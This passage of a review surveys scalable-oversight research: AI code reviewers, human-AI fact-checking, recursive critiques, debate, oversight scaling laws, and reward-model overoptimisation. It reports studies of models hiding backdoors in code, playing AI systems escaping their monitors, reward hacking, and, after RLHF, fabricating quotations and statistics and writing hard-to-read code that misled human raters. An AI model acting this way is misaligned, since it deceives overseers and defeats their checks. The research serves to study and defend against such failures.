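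Xi and colleagues got better results by training in two stages. They first rewarded the critic only for judging correctness, then also for giving useful feedback. With a small model on a standard set of competition problems, the critic's verdicts were correct 83% of the time, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. Final answers improved much less, from 46% to 49% correct. Detecting an error and explaining how to fix it are evidently different skills. The method also needs an answer key during training, and the tasks where people most need critics don't have one.

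### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI considered CriticGPT unsuitable for everyday use because it worked on short, isolated programs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI later trained for its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer comments on proposed changes to a larger body of code. It can search the rest of the code and run programs, which helped it catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

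Engineers tend to stop using a tool that wastes their time, so the team chose to miss some real bugs in return for fewer false alarms. It wanted the reviewer to make comments with a high value of:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that finding a real bug now saves an hour of work later, that checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 10. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is:

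60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) = 70p − 15

The comment is worth making if p is above about 21%. If catching the bug would save 1,000 minutes later, a probability of 1.5% is enough. But if a correction saves only 4 minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it's certainly correct, because checking it takes 5 minutes. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

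The reviewer checks every proposed change at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 outside changes a day. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors edited the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes.

An edit shows that the author took a comment seriously, but the comment may still have been wrong. These figures also leave out bugs that the reviewer missed. The lower rate for AI-written code might mean that the comments were less accurate, or that people pay less attention to code they haven't written. Trębacz and colleagues considered the two rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on AI-written code.

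They also tested how much computation reviewing takes, using bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs again with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. This supports Leike's assumption that judging is easier than producing, at least for code. But the reviewer found fewer of the known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on AI-written code fell faster as it was given less computation.

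One possible explanation is that the reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model, so they may overlook the same things. The test can't confirm or rule this out, because it includes only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found.

### Different reviewers for training and for people

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the model that grades code during training should differ from the reviewer that people see. In training, a missed bug is worse than a false alarm, because missing a bug means rewarding faulty code, while no person has to read the false alarms. The grader can also have extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the developer wanted. A reviewer for people often has only an incomplete description of the task, and people trust it less with each false alarm.

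Using one reviewer model both to train a coding agent and to help people check its code could make the reviewer worse at each. An agent trained too hard against the reviewer might learn to write overly cautious or stylised code that passes review but frustrates people. The reviewer would also be less useful as an independent check, since the agent would already have learned what gets past it.

Independent evidence on AI code review is mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark study, cites a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more serious ones. The reviews didn't save time either. Saunders and colleagues had also found that the extra flaws a critic helped raters find were mostly minor, though some were more serious.

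*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers. Many reported that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code. AI review may still help, since the teams under most pressure may also be the most likely to adopt it. Developers also worried about relying on it too much. Trębacz and colleagues call this risk serious because teams may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

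### Combinations that do worse than the better partner

Over-reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better. This can make people less accurate than they would be without the system. People can also under-rely on a system by ignoring good advice, which can make them less accurate than the system alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The researchers expressed every difference in standard deviations so that they could compare results across different tasks.

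On average, people working with an AI system did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 better than people alone. The result depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI system was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI system alone.

In each of two experiments, an AI system working alone was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system, which was still worse than the system alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system. Across all the experiments they analysed, showing people the system's confidence or an explanation made no significant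 difference on average.

This is a difficulty for recursive reward modelling, which adds help where people are weaker than the systems they judge. But the better of the two is not always the right standard. A designer can replace people with an AI judge only after establishing that the judge is accurate and applies the designer's intentions, which may be in doubt. Where people have to make the final judgement, it matters more whether they do better with assistance than without it, and they clearly did.

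How the AI system helps may matter too. In more than 95% of the cases, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input. Bowman and colleagues' participants could question their model at length, and they outperformed it even though it had outperformed them when they worked alone.

### Showing fact-checkers the evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for assistance that works even when the AI system is the stronger judge. They measured how well people and an AI fact-checker could tell whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

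The researchers first divided the sentences between the AI system and people. They ran the AI system 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI system was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide these 280 sentences and the AI system decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

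Next, they tested nine kinds of help on the sentences where the AI system was unsure. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Only one kind of help improved this significantly, to 73.3%. It showed raters the system's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict.

When raters saw the system's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence, they did very well on sentences it had judged correctly but significantly worse than unassisted raters on those it had got wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the evidence did better than unassisted raters on the sentences the system had judged correctly, and no worse on the others. A form of debate, in which raters saw one argument for each verdict, neither helped nor hurt them much. Jain and colleagues suspected that many of these raters had ignored the long text.

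With evidence and a majority vote, raters were right about 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. A gain of 13 percentage points on those sentences raised overall accuracy by only 2 points because the AI system still decided the other 85% of sentences.

Practice may account for some of this gain, since raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unassisted raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and dividing the sentences between them and the AI system gave 90.3%. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full reasoning with a verdict and confidence score made them significantly worse. A designer would therefore have to keep testing whether assistance helps as raters gain experience.

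Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) also found that fact-checking works best when an AI system decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. In their experiment, however, people gave the system's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

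### Assisted raters in 2026

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people over-relied on an AI model's suggestions for 122 difficult questions, on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly. On the questions it got wrong, their accuracy was 5 points higher than without help, though this could easily be chance.

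Many people who adopted a wrong suggestion would therefore probably have been wrong anyway. But copying can still harm training, because everyone who copies a wrong suggestion makes the same mistake, and a reward model will learn it.

Results were better in a legal setting. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns rulings that courts make when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers working alone were less accurate than the AI assistant on every legal requirement they checked. When they used the assistant, they followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes, and correct advice improved their accuracy more than wrong advice reduced it.

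AI laboratories seem to make limited use of such methods, at least in public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading laboratory putting scalable oversight protocols, such as those tested in research, into production. OpenAI's code reviewer comes close, since people there use one AI system every day to check the work of another. But its comments help engineers decide whether to accept a change, whereas recursive reward modelling would use AI-assisted human judgements to train the next system.

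## Experiments with more than one level of assistance

McAleese and colleagues wrote that they did not know when it would be right to add another recursive step beyond CriticGPT, such as training another model to criticise its critiques. Another level takes more time and can add errors. It is useful only if people judge a critique more reliably than the work itself. Later experiments tested this, some with people at every level and some with models.

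### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, began with people alone. They recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. The questions came from Chinese school, university and civil service exams, in five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions each. The work went in stages:

1. People answer a question and write out their reasoning.
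2. Someone else reads two of these solutions, writes a critique comparing them, and gives an answer.
3. Another person reads the two solutions and two critiques of them, writes a critique of the critiques, and gives an answer.

On the mathematics exam, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then to 91%. Accuracy on the other four sets also rose at every stage. People became more confident and usually took no longer, even though they had more to read. On Chinese reading, the average time fell from 18 minutes to 10.

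People at the later stages benefit from everyone else's work, so some improvement is unsurprising. A critique of critiques builds on two solutions and two critiques, so it takes about as much total effort as five separate answers. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took the same total effort.

| Exam | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | One critique of critiques |
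|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66% | 82% | 87% | 91% |
| English reading | 49% | 56% | 61% | 61% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 78% | 77% | 80% |
| Civil service | 70% | 84% | 85% | 86% |

Most of the gain in mathematics comes from the extra effort, since a simple vote among answers already reaches 82%. The critique of critiques beats the better of the two votes by 4 percentage points in mathematics and by 0 to 2 points elsewhere. The 4-point lead amounts to fewer than three questions out of 64, so the experiment is weak evidence that a second level of criticism is better than more criticism at the first level.

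Wen and colleagues also checked whether people were just siding with the majority of the answers they were shown. Always choosing the majority answer would have scored 81% in mathematics at the last stage, 10 points lower than people did. It would also have scored 3 to 7 points lower than people on the other four sets, so people were evidently weighing the arguments too.

On the mathematics and English exams, the researchers added one more stage, in which people judged critiques of critiques. Accuracy rose again, from 91% to 94% in mathematics and from 61% to 67% in English. But the people at every stage had similar abilities, whereas recursive reward modelling is meant for people judging work they could not have done themselves.

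### People judging a model's critiques of itself

Wen and colleagues came closer to that situation by choosing questions on which AI models did better than their participants. These were the last multiple-choice questions of the mathematics exam and a reading test for students of English. A model wrote solutions, critiques of the solutions, and critiques of the critiques. People answered each question after reading the model's work up to a given level. The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

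| | People alone | With solutions | With critiques added | With critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Reading the model's solutions made by far the biggest difference, 9 to 33 percentage points. After reading them, people were more accurate than the model's latest output in ten of the twelve comparisons, by as much as 9 points. This supports the basic idea that people can usefully judge a system that outperforms them.

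The case for more levels is weaker. Adding critiques helped in three out of four settings, but adding critiques of critiques hurt in three out of four. This last stage had helped on both exams when people wrote everything, possibly because different people make different mistakes, while a model criticising its own work tends to repeat its own mistakes.

The results from experiments without people fit that explanation. Across several models and five standard tests, critiques at any level mostly failed to improve on the models' first answers. At the highest level, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters answered correctly 99% of the time when both critiques it read were right, 52% when only one was right, and 1% when both were wrong.

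The model was therefore mostly repeating its inputs, and could hardly identify which side of a disagreement was right. Another model, Gemma2 9B, recovered from two wrong solutions 14% of the time when criticising them directly, but only 3% at the highest level. A mistake shared by both inputs almost always carried over to the next level, and extra levels made recovery less likely.

Critiques did bring some gains on questions that a model often got wrong. But Wen and colleagues had selected these questions because the first answers were poor, and a fresh attempt at questions selected this way will tend to look better even if the critique adds nothing.

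### Success rates when the overseer is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured single steps of oversight and then calculated how well a chain of them would work. They had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. For each game, every model received one rating as an overseer and another as the system being overseen. The ratings follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in the units used for chess:

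P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d = rating of the overseen system − rating of the overseer

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one time in eleven, or 9%.

The researchers then compared these game ratings with each model's general ability, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat among models too weak to play it, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and finally level off once more ability no longer helps. A simple counting game followed this pattern. The four games about oversight gave quite different results:

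- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify a killer among them. Villagers gained more from general ability than killers did.
- **Debate.** A judge chooses between two debaters who defend opposite answers. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.
- **Backdoor code.** One model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the program. General ability helped the attacker much more than the inspector. This was mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, and not because their working backdoors were harder to spot.
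- **Wargames.** A model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, while another plays its monitor. More capable monitors did better, but more capable escapers did not.

In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the designer multiplies the steps' probabilities of success to get the probability that the whole chain succeeds. Adding steps narrows the gap between overseer and overseen model at each step but creates more opportunities to fail.

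An invented example shows how these effects balance. Suppose that the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that game ratings rise point for point with general ability. In one version of the game, the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and in the other, neither side has an advantage.

| Steps | Success at each step, overseer favoured | Success of the whole chain, overseer favoured | Success of the whole chain, neither favoured |
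|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

Four steps are best when the game favours the overseer. When it favours neither side, every extra step makes oversight worse. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is always best in that case if both sides gain equally from general ability. Splitting a large capability gap into smaller steps therefore helps only if overseeing an equally capable system is already fairly easy.

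They calculated the chance of success in their own games, using the best number of steps, when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer. It was 52% for debate, 14% for Mafia, 10% for backdoor code and 9% for wargames. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. All four generally fell as the gap widened.

In Mafia, debate and wargames, where overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In backdoor code, two steps were best for a limited range of gaps, and beyond that range one step was best again.

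Engels and colleagues did not run these chains. Their calculation treats the steps as independent, although they acknowledge that errors at one step may affect the next. It also assumes that a model can be trusted to oversee the next one once its own overseer has won. The models acted deceptively because their prompts told them to, so the percentages are better for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting whether any kind would work.

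### Judges who check the criticism and judges who don't

Experiments from 2026 give a clearer idea of when even one level of criticism helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles. Another copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions after hearing only from the model that had produced them.

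Earlier research had found that debate helped most when the judge could not see the text under discussion, so some of the benefit came from debaters quoting it. Here the judge could see both the problem and the solution, so the critic could help only by making the solution easier to judge.

The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. One of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference. Where it helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Wrongly accepted solutions, like missed bugs, are the mistakes that matter most in training.

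In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at judging solutions than at producing them. It solved 60 to 74% of the problems, but judged solutions correctly 76 to 91% of the time. So the assumption behind recursive reward modelling, that judging is easier than doing, held even in the two pairs where the critic didn't help.

In the successful pairs, the critic judged solutions more accurately than the weaker model, which acted as the judge, did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no more accurate than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking for itself. When one judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself 82% of the time, but with a critic this fell to 31%.

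*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of their own study, describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to construct a tree, a branching network, with n points and a given total s. It rejected a request only if s was less than n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and a case where the program would fail, with n and s both equal to 3. The minimum there is 5, so no such tree exists. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

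In the other example, a program gave the wrong answer when n was 0, and the critic reported this correctly and plainly. The judge drew up a table of cases that included a special rule for zero, although the program had no such rule, and confidently dismissed the objection. The judge only had to look at the code to see that the critic was right.

Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases whether or not they saw replies to the critic's opening statement. In the 2018 analogy with complexity theory, every reply lets the method handle a wider range of problems, but these judges got nearly all the benefit from one objection. The researchers left open whether replies would be more useful in training, where models could learn to make better ones.

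Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable. A designer can still apply the test directly, by measuring whether the critic is more accurate than the judge on a small set of problems with known answers, then reading some of the judge's verdicts to see whether it checks the criticism. Accuracy can't be compared this way on a task where nobody knows the right answers.

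### Weak models as critics

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles and made the weaker model the critic. It only suggests what might need attention, such as a missing condition, and doesn't have to decide whether the answer is right. The stronger model then revises its own answer. Many people already work with AI systems this way on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

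With critiques from a model about a quarter of its size, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 62% to 72% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52% on graduate-level science questions. In another pair, the critic solved only 40% of 60 competition mathematics problems. Its critiques raised the stronger model's score from 72% to 75%, a difference of two problems.

Some of this improvement may come from having a second try, since the stronger model did not revise its answers in the comparison without critiques. Jin and colleagues also tested harmful critiques, chosen where possible because they had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They gave the stronger model sixteen attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On instruction-following tasks, the model solved 78% without revising, 91% with ordinary critiques and 88% with harmful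 ones. On science questions, the figures were 84%, 90% and 83%. The content of the critique therefore seems to matter for science questions, whereas almost any prompt to revise helped with following instructions.

The researchers then trained the stronger model to give, without seeing a critique, the response it would have given after reading one. Its accuracy on science questions rose from 38% to a peak of 43% during training, but fell back to 39% by the end. Its accuracy on following instructions rose from 62% to 69% and stayed there. Training used only critiques that had led to a correct revised answer, so the method, like Critique-RL, needs an answer key.

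### Flawed arguments that nobody can pin down

In the tree example, the judge could check the flaw in a few lines once the critic had found it. The obfuscated arguments problem arises when an argument is wrong but even critics as capable as the system that wrote it can't find the flaw, and neither can anyone else.

Suppose an AI system defends a plan with an argument of 1,000 steps. Each step looks sound, but one is false, and even the system may not know which. A critic may strongly suspect that the conclusion is wrong, but it needs to name the false step to convince a person. If it picks a step at random, it has a one in a thousand chance of being right. It could say that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. The person then has to accept some false arguments or reject every argument of this length, including the sound ones.

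More levels of criticism don't solve the problem if the critics of the critic can't find the false step either. Training may also make the problem worse, because it rewards arguments whose flaws nobody can find. We can learn little from the experiments described above about how common such arguments would be, since their tasks were short and had known answers. Elasky and colleagues say that the theoretical analysis of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their set-up.

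In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate, a form of debate meant to avoid the problem. Its guarantees hold only under certain conditions. One is that the side making the case knows how to answer the claims correctly, which may not be true of a system that has reached a correct conclusion by intuition.

Leike responded to limits of this kind by arguing that recursive reward modelling only has to work until AI systems can take over alignment research. On that view, obfuscated arguments are a serious obstacle only if they become common before then. But alignment research involves long arguments that are hard to check, so obfuscated arguments could appear in the work that is supposed to replace the method.

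Researchers also disagree about how much would remain to be done. In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of current alignment research, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving co-invented AI debate and is now chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them would be able to align superintelligent systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

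Their disagreement matters for Leike's answer because a method that works for a limited time is valuable if people can use that time to solve the rest of the problem. If Yudkowsky is right about human institutions, people probably could not do that, even if the method worked as well as Leike hoped.

### Training only on what people can judge

A designer could instead avoid judging the hardest work altogether, by training a system on tasks that people can judge and relying on it to behave as well on harder ones. Research on whether this works is known as weak-to-strong generalisation. Collin Burns and colleagues, including Leike, introduced the approach in 2023. A weak model takes the place of people and labels examples, with some mistakes, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They then measure how much of the stronger model's ability the imperfect labels bring out:

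share of the gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, training on the weak model's labels has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

A student can outperform its teacher in this way because a pretrained model may already have learned the relevant distinction, so the labels only need to indicate which distinction to use. If the teacher's mistakes are irregular, the correct rule may be easier to learn than the mistakes. A student that fits every label, including the mistaken ones, does no better than its teacher. Jin and colleagues cite theoretical work that relates the improvement to how much the student's answers differ from the weak labels.

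The method is therefore least suited to mistakes that follow a pattern. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, the student can easily learn that preference, and nothing in the ratings marks it as an error. Jin and colleagues also cite a study in which strong models behaved as intended on matters within their weak supervisor's knowledge but remained misaligned on others. Testing such a model only on tasks that people can judge would not reveal the misalignment.

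## Systems that learned to please their raters

Systematic mistakes in the reward become more dangerous when a system trains by reinforcement learning, because training pushes the system towards outputs that those mistakes favour. The reward model may mispredict what raters would say, or the raters themselves may misjudge the outputs. People who look at the outputs will usually notice the reward model's mistakes, but the raters' mistakes are harder to catch because the people who were supposed to notice a bad output have already missed it.

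### Summaries that scored higher and got worse

Stiennon and colleagues saw a reward model fail in this way when they trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. Some training improved the summaries, but too much made them worse by human judgement, even though the reward model scored them highly. The Atari agents trained on frozen reward models had failed similarly.

Finding out exactly when quality starts to fall takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a model in place of the raters.

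1. They took a reward model with six billion parameters, built for InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold reward model.
2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.
4. They optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked its gold score as they went.

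The smaller model acts as an ordinary reward model, and the gold model replaces the raters. Because the gold model can score any number of answers, the researchers could measure how far the policy's real performance fell short of what the smaller model predicted.

### Where the curve peaks

Gao and colleagues used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers to each prompt and selects the one the reward model scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

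They measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the starting policy by the KL divergence, and used its square root, d, as the distance. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9, so d is about 2.4. The researchers set the starting policy's average score to zero and found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

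best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β reflects how much the reward model's errors worsen them later. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

Multiplied out, the best-of-n formula is αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero when:

d = α / (2β)

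The gold score at that point is α² / (4β). The curve is symmetrical, so the gain falls back to zero at twice this distance. The following numbers are for an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |

In this example, going from 147 answers to 22,000 takes 150 times as much work and brings no improvement. The score from the smaller reward model would keep rising all the way down the table, so a designer who looked only at that score would see no reason to stop.

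The reinforcement-learning curve peaks when ln d = α/β − 1, and the gold score there is βd. Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to results already known. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Designers therefore can't avoid overoptimisation just by dropping the separate reward model. Correcting for a bias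 towards long answers didn't remove it either, and may have made it worse.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Random error in the reward model explains part of the shortfall. Suppose each learned score is the true score plus some random error. An answer with a very high learned score is then likely to be both good and lucky. Under simple assumptions, the expected gain is:

true gain = learned gain × variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

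If errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better on average. This makes optimisation less effective, but the true score should still rise whenever the learned score does, so such errors can't explain why the gold score fell.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in nearly all the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then lengthens its answers well past the point where extra length helps. The researchers had seen InstructGPT-style policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

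Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the best-of-n formula, halving β without changing α doubles both the distance to the peak and the score there. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, whereas training on the same ones four times made no difference.

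*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since provided a formula that includes the number of comparisons. Its gold model had 70 billion parameters, and its learned reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the results, so a designer might use it to judge how much feedback a planned amount of optimisation needs.

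Two of the results from 2022 were surprising. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but did not overoptimise more. The usual remedy, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

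Their formula supports collecting fresh feedback instead. Suppose a designer divides the same total distance into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons at each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, reinforcement learning ends with a gold score of:

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The improvement is βd ln k, so each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. This growth can't continue for ever, and the researchers did not test the assumptions. But the formula fits what happened in Atari, where lasting reward hacking appeared only when the reward model was frozen.

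Evaluation assistance would do little about this kind of failure. It makes raters' judgements more accurate, but a reward model can mispredict accurate judgements too. Assistance could make the problem worse if it slowed raters down enough that the designer collected far fewer comparisons.

Gao and colleagues note that overoptimisation can also arise when the labels themselves don't match what people want, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Their experiment leaves out this source because the gold model is right by definition. They point to recursive reward modelling as a way to reduce the problem.

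### Finding wrongly scored answers before training does

A designer can search for answers that the reward model scores wrongly and correct the model before training a policy on it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search. They look for clearly good or bad answers that get the wrong score, such as a harmful answer with a high reward.

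To produce one, they train a language model on comparisons with the choices reversed, so that it writes answers people would reject. At each step, the method considers the likeliest next words and picks the one with the highest value of:

reward for the text so far + λ × log(probability of the next word)

The reward steers the text towards whatever the reward model overrates, and the probability keeps it readable. Reddy and colleagues used much the same formula to invent episodes for an agent. Pathmanathan and Huang look for good answers that the reward model underrates by starting from a model trained on the original comparisons and searching for low rewards instead.

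They then check whether the invented bad answer scores higher than the good answer in the original comparison. If it does, they add the pair to the data with the correct label and train a new reward model. They do this for only the 5% of comparisons that the reward model already fits best, because earlier work suggests that these comparisons influence the model most.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained reward models on answers with added padding, repeated phrases, or harmful words misspelt or put in capitals. On average, these changes misled the retrained models less often, and accuracy on ordinary answers did not fall.

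The search was clearly better than simpler methods at finding good answers with low scores, but only about as good at finding bad answers with high scores. Reinforcement learning exploits the bad answers with high scores, so the search's advantage is smallest on the errors that matter most. The method also uses the original comparisons to determine which answers are good. If raters like flattery, the search will treat a flattering answer as good and leave its high score unchanged.

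### Wrong answers that raters accepted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF can make a model better at fooling people. The researchers used two tasks for which they knew the correct answers.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

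The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. For each task, they sampled 250 questions and had raters judge the model's output from before and after RLHF. The raters didn't know which version they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models, one trained on the judgements of people who assessed similar arguments without a time limit and the other on ordinary users' choices on Chatbot Arena. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

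| | Change in raters' approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed does not explain the increase. With the specialised reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

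The researchers found that before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. When asked about open-access publishing, it made up quotations with detailed economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

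The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated loops. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

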